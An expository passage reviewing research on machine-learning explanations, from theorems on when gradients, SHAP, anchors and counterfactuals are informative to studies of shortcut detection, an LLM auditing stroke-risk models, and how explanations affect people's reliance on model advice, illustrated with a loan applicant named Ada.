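Both formulas give her a score of 5. With a debt of 10, she would score 30 and be approved under the real formula, but score 10 and be refused under the flat one. The table shows which explanations would reveal which formula applies to her. Shapley values are in the order income, debt, late payment, and both reference applicants have an income of 50 and no late payment.

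| Explanation | Real formula | Flat formula | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for income and debt | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | no |
| Shapley values, reference debt of 15 | −10, 0, −20 | −10, 0, −20 | no |
| Shapley values, reference debt of 5 | −10, −20, −10 | −10, −10, −20 | yes |
| Anchor: late payment, debt above 10, income at most 50 | always refused | always refused | no |
| Counterfactual: no late payment | approved (25) | approved (25) | no |
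| Counterfactual: debt of 10 | approved (30) | refused (10) | yes |

All these explanations are faithful, but only two help Ada choose between the formulas, and only because she has so few possibilities to consider. For example, she could not use the Shapley values with a reference debt of 5 to determine an unknown debt limit. If she had no idea what the formula might look like, those values would give her no guarantee about the score of a randomly chosen applicant.

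### How simple the model has to be

Günther and colleagues proved that if the background class is rich enough, all four types of explanation they studied are uninformative for every model in the class and practically every input. A known limit on the model's complexity makes the explanations informative again.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limited slope | slope and curvature both have known limits |
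| SHAP values (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the depth has a known limit, or the slope does and the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |

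The proofs all use the same trick, which is easiest to see with gradients. Suppose a function gives Ada the right score, and we have a finite list of other applicants. None of them will have exactly her income and debt, so some small region around her contains nobody on the list. Inside that region, we can reshape the function to have the gradient Ada was told, then join it smoothly to the rest. The new function fits the explanation and gives everyone on the list the same score as before, so the gradient doesn't rule out any scores for them.

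A limit on curvature prevents this, but a limit on slope alone doesn't, because a function can change direction quickly without being steep. Ada's gradient predicts a score of 10 at a debt of 10. If the lender guaranteed that the slope never changes by more than 0.4 for each thousand of debt, the true score there could differ from 10 by at most 0.4 × 5² ÷ 2 = 5 points. Ada would then know that a debt of 10 was not enough. Her real lender could not give that guarantee, because its formula jumps by 20 points.

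SHAP values draw on a larger part of the input space, but they depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one exact value with Ada's. If every feature is a finely measured number, a random applicant will almost never share a value with her. A deep enough tree can then isolate each applicant on the list in a tiny leaf without changing the SHAP values. A tree with a depth of 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can isolate only a few applicants. This argument does not apply directly to Ada's case, because many applicants share her late payment. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP can be uninformative for much simpler models if two features always move together, because the values then depend on combinations of inputs that never occur.

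Anchors and counterfactuals are informative, even for very complex models, if they carry a stronger guarantee. An anchor with 100% precision determines the outcome for everyone who meets its conditions, whereas at 95% the exceptions could include any finite list of applicants who meet them. If a counterfactual is the closest one, everyone closer to Ada must get the same decision as she did. Most software cannot guarantee that it has found the closest one, but adding the score can make up for this. A debt of 10 thousand would put Ada 10 points above the pass mark, so if the score never changed by more than 2 points per thousand, any debt up to 15 thousand would also pass. But Ada was refused with a debt of 15 thousand, so her lender's formula breaks that limit.

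Informativeness is a low standard, since an explanation meets it by narrowing down how the model could behave in even a tiny region. Showing that explanations fail this standard is therefore a strong result, while showing that they meet it is a fairly weak one. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation, and leave open how much information a person needs to act.

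### Objections to the theorems

The proofs depend on functions that behave one way for Ada and quite differently for an applicant who owes a penny less, and nobody builds a lending model like that. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested whether the problem also occurs in neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, including credit approvals and photographs. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular data, but no method did so on the images. The networks were small, but the results show that the problem is not confined to contrived functions.

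The success of the simpler methods on tabular data suggests that the objection is partly right. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that models trained on such data are often quite simple. Other experiments show that explanations can help people or programs predict a trained model's behaviour, as anchors did for Ribeiro's students and self-explanations did for Mayne's language-model readers. The theorems show only that explanations of complex models come with no guarantee, so such explanations could still be right most of the time. But someone who receives a single explanation cannot tell whether it is misleading. The background class also represents what the recipient knows, so if a lender uses a shallow tree but doesn't tell Ada, she cannot rely on that fact.

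Günther and colleagues proved that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as they do not overlap). Each explanation can be satisfied by changing the function in a tiny region, and a rich class of functions allows all of these changes at once. Each extra prediction still shows how the model treats another applicant, but the explanation attached to it adds no certainty. This standard is strict because it rules out only impossible functions, not unlikely ones. Large collections of explanations might be more informative under a theory that allowed for probable conclusions, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work.

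Günther and colleagues accept that exploration needs no guarantee. An engineer who reads in an explanation that a model relies on a watermark can remove the watermark and check. If the explanation was wrong, she has lost only a little time. Ada can't run such a test unless the lender lets her query the model, and acting on a bad explanation could cost her a year of savings. For high-stakes uses like hers, they recommend adding information to the explanation, such as how complex or stable the model is. One of them, Ulrike von Luxburg, proposes attaching "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations, in the abstract of a talk she is due to give in December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026). For Ada, this might be a statement such as "with your income and payment record, any debt of 10 thousand or less would be approved", which the lender could check before sending it.

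### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about the thing it predicts. They might train a network to recognise a disease, find out which features it relies on, and take those features as clues to how the disease works. Oh and Jin argue that this last inference does not follow, however good the model and the explanation are. Scientists call a model reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation faithful if it matches the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

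Suppose the lender's formula predicts very well who will fail to repay, and a faithful explanation shows that it deducts 20 points for a late payment combined with a large debt. The explanation still does not show that late payments cause people to default, because losing a job might cause both.

A model can match every outcome and still work differently from the world, just as two lenders' programs can reach identical scores by different steps. Even a perfect explanation of a perfect model could therefore leave a gap between understanding the model and understanding the world. A more detailed explanation, such as a map of the network's internal steps, would add only to what scientists know about the network.

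Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough for someone who only wants good predictions, and that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world, but only with outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from better-understood systems, or the prospect of an experiment. Without that support, scientists cannot distinguish a real clue from a quirk of the training data. For instance, a bank could test whether paying off debt makes people safer borrowers by helping a randomly chosen group of customers pay off their debts and comparing their later repayments with everyone else's.

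## Do explanations help engineers find faults?

Approximate explanations should be most useful in debugging, because engineers can check them against the model. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations and found that the organisations used explanations mainly for debugging. Most of the explanations went to engineers who were checking a model before release, and few went to the people the model affected. The most common type was a ranking of features by importance, usually computed with Shapley values. Engineers checked whether the top features made sense. None of the people interviewed had deployed a global explanation.

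The organisations did not show explanations to outsiders, partly because some were too slow to compute on demand and some could have exposed private data. Another reason was that explanations often contradicted the judgement of experts such as loan officers, partly because the models had learned accidental patterns in their training data. Such a contradiction is awkward in a letter to a customer, but it gives an engineer something useful to investigate.

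The professionals whom Vitale and colleagues surveyed liked the attributions they saw, but that survey measured opinions, not how many errors people caught.

### Faults that heat maps exposed

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers made heat maps using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's score back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs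 had a tag naming their source.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs to check this. Removing the tag greatly reduced the older model's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heat maps because they show directly that the tag changes the older model's output.

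Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps by hand, so the same researchers developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis):

1. The software computes a heat map for every picture of a class.
2. It measures how similar each map is to the others.
3. It sorts the maps into clusters.
4. A person looks at each cluster and judges whether the model is using a legitimate clue.

SpRAy found the source tag again, and also a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software adds to make pictures square, because the padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue.

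*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers audited hundreds of models, all variations on a design typical of dozens of published studies. The models did worse on X-rays from new sources, and the researchers then looked for the reason. According to the preprint, heat maps often highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, and these markers differed in style between the Covid-positive and Covid-negative datasets. The maps also highlighted the edges of the images and arrows that appeared in only one data source.

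The heat maps helped explain a failure that new data had already revealed. Some maps highlighted the lungs, so an engineer who looked at only a few, without testing the models on new data, might have found them reassuring.

### Planted bugs

Researchers can measure how often explanations miss a fault by planting faults themselves. Success stories don't show this, because faults that nobody finds go unreported. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network could classify empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

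Researchers compared the heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on a scale where identical images score 1, and the other two scored below 0.1. Most methods therefore gave at least a visible hint that the model was using the background as a shortcut.

The same methods were little help in finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared two heat maps for each mislabelled picture, one from the faulty network and one from a network trained with the correct label. The maps' similarity scores were between 0.73 and 0.99, so an engineer could hardly have told them apart. This is not surprising, because a heat map shows where in the picture the evidence is, and labelling a bird "dog" doesn't change where the bird is.

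In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most participants said the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. When the heat maps were made with integrated gradients, the model's median rating was 3, the same as for a model without bugs.

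### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

An engineer who suspects a particular shortcut knows which inputs to examine and what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the engineer has no such suspicion. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to pictures it had assigned to other classes changed its answer to the class linked to the signal more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time.

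When a picture contained the tag, the faulty networks' heat maps highlighted it. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at pictures without one. The maps also raised false alarms. On dog photographs, the similarity between plain gradient maps and a map that marks only the tag was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the clean one, so an engineer would have suspected both. TCAV, which tests only for concepts that the user chooses, raised fewer false alarms. Neither method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

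The measurements for unknown shortcuts are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion. On pictures without the tag, the similarity between the faulty and clean networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods. This is fairly weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. But an engineer rarely has a clean copy of the model for comparison, and without one would not know which differences matter.

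The 2022 paper also describes a study in which 200 people rated whether they would recommend a model. The researchers told half of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
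| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model.

The lending model shows why discovery is harder. Suppose the lender meant to set the debt limit at 14, but an engineer typed 10. Late payers with debts between 10 and 14 would then wrongly lose 20 points. Ada's Shapley values, measured against the reference applicant who owes 5, are the same under either limit, so they don't reveal the mistake. But an engineer who suspects the limit is wrong can test a late payer with an income of 40 and a debt of 12, who will score 8 instead of the intended 28.

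Engineers can run that check without an explanation. Once they have a specific suspicion, they can often test it by changing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Explanations would help most when nobody knows what to look for, but the evidence that they help is weakest in that case.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Engineers can also miss a fault that is plainly visible. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Five used SHAP. The other six used charts of a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted common problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages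 with the average. This produced a spike at 38 in the charts.

On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Four participants questioned the spike, and one noticed that the same type of job appeared under three names. Ten had doubts about using a model trained on 1994 data today, but the researchers had specifically asked them about that. The participants' average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

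Eleven people from one company are a small sample, so Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real charts. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Participants who used the additive model's charts read them more accurately than those who used SHAP's.

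### Automated searches for shortcuts

Software can help engineers discover faults by suggesting possible ones for people to check. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy and several methods for repairing models. Most of their datasets had only 800 training pictures, with as few as eight in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. SpRAy worked poorly when these exceptions were so rare or the features were complex. Most of the repair methods required labels showing which pictures contained the shortcut, and these had to come from SpRAy or from someone labelling the pictures by hand.

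Explanation-based repairs generally did better than the alternatives. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters each picture just enough to change the model's answer. An expert, or a model standing in for one, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If a fainter watermark changes the model's answer from "smiling" to "not smiling", the expert labels the altered picture "smiling" and adds it to the training data. The method requires an expert or model that can recognise the correct answer, but not a list of shortcuts.

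Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a method for text classifiers that uses no attributions:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. The software keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier favours that label even in examples where the label is wrong.
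4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the software measures how the classifier's prediction changes.

The last step separates patterns the classifier relies on from those that are only in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was strongly associated with one label, but neither classifier relied on it. An engineer who looked only at the data would have wrongly reported it as a fault in the models.

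Ravuru and Srivastava chose these two models because earlier research had found some of their shortcuts, so the test mostly shows that the method can rediscover known faults. The method cannot find a shortcut that can't be written as a line of code, such as a writing style. It also often removes several patterns in one edit, so the measured effect of any single pattern may be too large.

### Thirty-two stroke models and one language model

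In November 2026, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had a language model do the whole audit. They used data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train four types of model (logistic regression, an additive model with some interactions, boosted decision trees and a neural network). Each type predicted two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, from 25 facts about the patient. This gave eight clean models, and Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each:

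- One copy predicted too low a risk for a particular group, such as patients over 80 with a certain type of stroke.
- One reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age.
- One had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 179.

The errors for groups and steps were one unit of log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds its terms. Lowering the log-odds by one unit reduces a predicted risk from 50% to 27%.

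OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run code and query the model, but could not see the model's internals and did not know that anyone had planted flaws. The median audit took 16 minutes. Each audit produced a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships.

The surrogates had high fidelity, with an average R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for one an analyst designed. But they had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. A formula that long is too much for a doctor to take in at a glance, though software can still test it. When Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks, the surrogates barely improved (0.951 instead of 0.947). Liu and Yang did not test whether weights help to find flaws.

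GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 models three times. It found the planted flaw in 23 of them every time, or in 69 of 72 audits. It missed the smallest of the reversed effects in all three audits. A script by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws, but they had designed it for these three types of flaw and given it a list of established risk factors.

The audits also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang decided in advance that a reported group error or step would pass their check only if the model showed it with an average size of at least 0.25. A reported reversal had to match the factor's average effect. They expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 655 of the 1,089 checkable reports (60%) did. Afterwards they examined what the failed reports described.

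| What the check showed | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present in the model, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true only for some patients (at least 5%) | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row described small steps in the tree-based and additive models, whose predictions naturally move in steps. The median step was 0.15, enough to raise a risk of 50% to about 54%. Most of the failed reports were therefore true but trivial. About one in seven checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

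GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, which would save an engineer a lot of sorting. But it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first problem on those lists passed the check in only six audits, and in 11 it was not found in the model at all. An engineer who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore can't trust even the first item without checking it. Checking requires only more queries, so Liu and Yang suggest that a program test every report before a person reads it.

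The instructions named the three types of problem to look for but did not mention planted flaws. The experiment therefore falls between confirming a suspicion and discovering an unknown fault, and it does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would do with a type of flaw it had not been told about.

The audits were much less useful for learning about stroke. An accurate description of a model includes the noise the model has learned. Of 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the clean models, 11% also held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. After Liu and Yang removed the relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held, compared with 30% for a simple statistical scan.

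## Do explanations help people who decide with a model's advice?

Doctors, loan officers and others who receive a model's advice judge one case at a time, and they can rarely run the tests that engineers use to check an explanation. Suppose Ada's lender passes its model's recommendation to a loan officer, who makes the final decision. An explanation is useful if it helps him follow the recommendation when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

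### Why trust and accuracy do not measure it

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) objects that trust is an attitude while reliance is behaviour, and either can change without the other. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

Confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, again after seeing a model's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation of that answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. Satisfaction can mislead too. In a second experiment with 100 students, those who saw the model's probability for each option found the display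 clearer than those who saw explanations did, but they were not significantly more accurate.

Even a study that measures accuracy can miss what people are doing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. Their advice came from the language model GPT-5.1 and was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw a short explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

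| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Decided correctly | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The participants in the last column decided better because they agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the model had been right only half of the time and people had behaved the same way, 55.8% of decisions would have been correct without the extra information and 56.4% with it. Participants would have done best by always following the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

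Explanations alone raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. They made people follow correct advice more often (74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%), but there was no sign that people became better at spotting wrong advice. The separate verdicts had a similar effect, but only when they agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as evidence. When the two verdicts conflicted, participants behaved as if they had not seen them.

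### What explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies in which people chose between two options, such as whether a review was positive or negative. It reports the results as standardised differences, which are the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

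| Advice with explanations compared with | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Advice alone, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations amounts to 6 extra correct decisions in 100, and a difference of 0.09 to just one. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice scores higher than a randomly chosen person with no support about 64% of the time, but higher than one with unexplained advice only about 53% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

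Even the one extra correct decision is doubtful, because the average effect was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in high-risk studies, such as those that did not describe how they assigned people to groups, and too small to distinguish from zero in the studies with the lowest risk.

The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. The estimate was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals (a category in which Haag included anchors). Removing five unusual results left the overall estimate at 0.10 and eliminated most of the variation between studies, so the small average doesn't seem to come from many large gains and losses cancelling out. But Haag's analysis covers only accuracy on two-way choices, so explanations might still save time or teach people something they can use later.

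Experts can show the same pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Whether people need to see how their decisions turn out

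People may need practice to learn when a model is wrong, but most experiments give them little. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on whether each decision was correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

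Berger and colleagues used a stricter baseline than Haag. They compared people working with a model to either the people or the model alone, whichever did better, and called the standardised difference synergy. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11), so the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, synergy was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48) and the estimate came from only 24 results. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

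Berger and colleagues infer that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the model is. This is plausible, but none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that gave feedback may also have differed in their tasks, participants or models. The pattern remained after Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study features that Vaccaro's team had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. The negative figure also doesn't prove that explanations did harm. Vaccaro's team had found that synergy tends to be negative whenever the model is better than the people, because overriding a better adviser usually makes decisions worse.

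Feedback is also hard to get in some of the jobs where explanations matter most. A lender may wait years to learn whether an approved customer repays, and it never learns whether Ada would have repaid the loan it refused her.

### A clear model and a flat with three bathrooms

An explanation may fail to help because it is unfaithful to the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled this out by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. One version of the model used two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) and another used eight, but both gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference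 in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model followed theirs, even though in the first experiment they said they had more confidence in it. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better by accepting the model's prediction.

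The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the wrong prediction than people who could not, although the weights could have helped them notice the problem. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole country.

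The other two experiments suggest that people had been too busy with the weights to notice the bathrooms. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. When a one-sentence note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The note helped people catch the error more than the weights did, even though the weights described the model completely and accurately.

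### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect experts from a model with a systematic fault. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned them to see a model's predictions with or without image-based explanations. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models.

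The clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model's predictions and explanations than without a model. With biased predictions they were 11.3 points less accurate, and explanations did not restore the lost accuracy, according to Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary of the study. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it does not measure what the explanations added.

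The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An engineer checking the model for shortcuts might have taken this as a warning. A clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and then make the diagnosis without it. The explanation helps only with the first step. The clinicians were working from case descriptions rather than treating patients, so the size of the effect could differ on a ward.

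### Arguments written to persuade

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how such arguments affect people's decisions. Its 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter saw only this prediction, while the rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

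The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but people followed the model more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme style had a weaker one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which may be why people's accuracy stayed the same. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they had the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% of those given either style of persuasive explanation, although this difference could be due to chance.

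These participants got the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend, and explanations still did not make them more accurate than the prediction alone did. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from. The experiment also does not show the effect of feedback, because everyone received it. Explanations from newer models may be more convincing than GPT-4o's, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of more recent models and did not expect very different results.

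### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who overrely on a model are often making a sensible choice about effort. They can do the task themselves, check the model's answer, or accept it. If checking takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer. In many earlier experiments, checking was about as hard as doing the task. For example, reading an explanation of the answer to a comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage.

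The loan officer faces the same choice. Suppose one in ten recommendations is wrong, and each wrong decision adds an hour to his work. Catching every error would save him an average of six minutes per application, so he has no reason to spend 20 minutes reassessing each one. But if an explanation lists Ada's late payment, he can check in one minute whether the record is really hers. That check is worth his time if false records cause at least a sixth of the errors.

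Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones they reduced it, because checking the AI's suggestion was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, but anyone can check a maze's solution on the spot, which is rarely true of a diagnosis or a loan decision.

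Other experiments mostly fit this account. In their third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from a model that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, well above the model's 60%. The students who saw explanations followed right answers more often (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% instead of 27.5%). Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, which the used-car experiment did not show.

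Explanations helped with logic and not with visual puzzles, possibly because a reader can check a logical argument line by line against the question but has to translate a written account of a puzzle back into shapes. But explanations written by human experts raised the logic score only to 55.5%, so putting an explanation in words was not enough. Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause, because each group had only 20 students and the two tasks used different models.

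Direct access to evidence also seems to help. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people trace a chatbot's claim about data back to the steps of the analysis. People rated incorrect claims as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had the program code or no explanation. The study did not measure decisions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reported a fact-checking experiment in which people consistently used the underlying evidence to check a model's verdict, but used it less often when they also had a written explanation. They returned to the evidence when the explanation seemed weak or flawed, so a convincing explanation can take the place of checking the evidence.

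The clinicians' results are harder to explain. Seeing that a model has highlighted bone takes little effort, but it did not help them recover from the model's errors. A clinician who noticed the bad reason still had to find the right diagnosis, which took as much work as before. The results for the New York apartments fit better, since eight weights take more work to read than a note about an odd layout.

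An explanation therefore has to make the model's answer easier to check, and an accurate description of the model may not do that. The loan officer can find out whether the late payment is Ada's, but he cannot look up whether she would repay the loan, however well he understands why the model predicts she would not.

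## What a person refused by a model can learn and contest

Ada knows things that a loan officer cannot easily find out, such as whether the late payment on her record is hers. After the lender refuses her, she may want an explanation so she can understand what happened, do better next time, or show that the decision was wrong.

These aims require different information. To understand the refusal, Ada needs to know which of her details the lender used and how they affected her score. To do better next time, she needs to know of a change she can make that will get her approved. To have the refusal reversed, she needs evidence about her own case that the lender cannot reasonably ignore.

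### What the law entitles her to

If Ada lives in the European Union, three laws may entitle her to an explanation.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What Ada can ask for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
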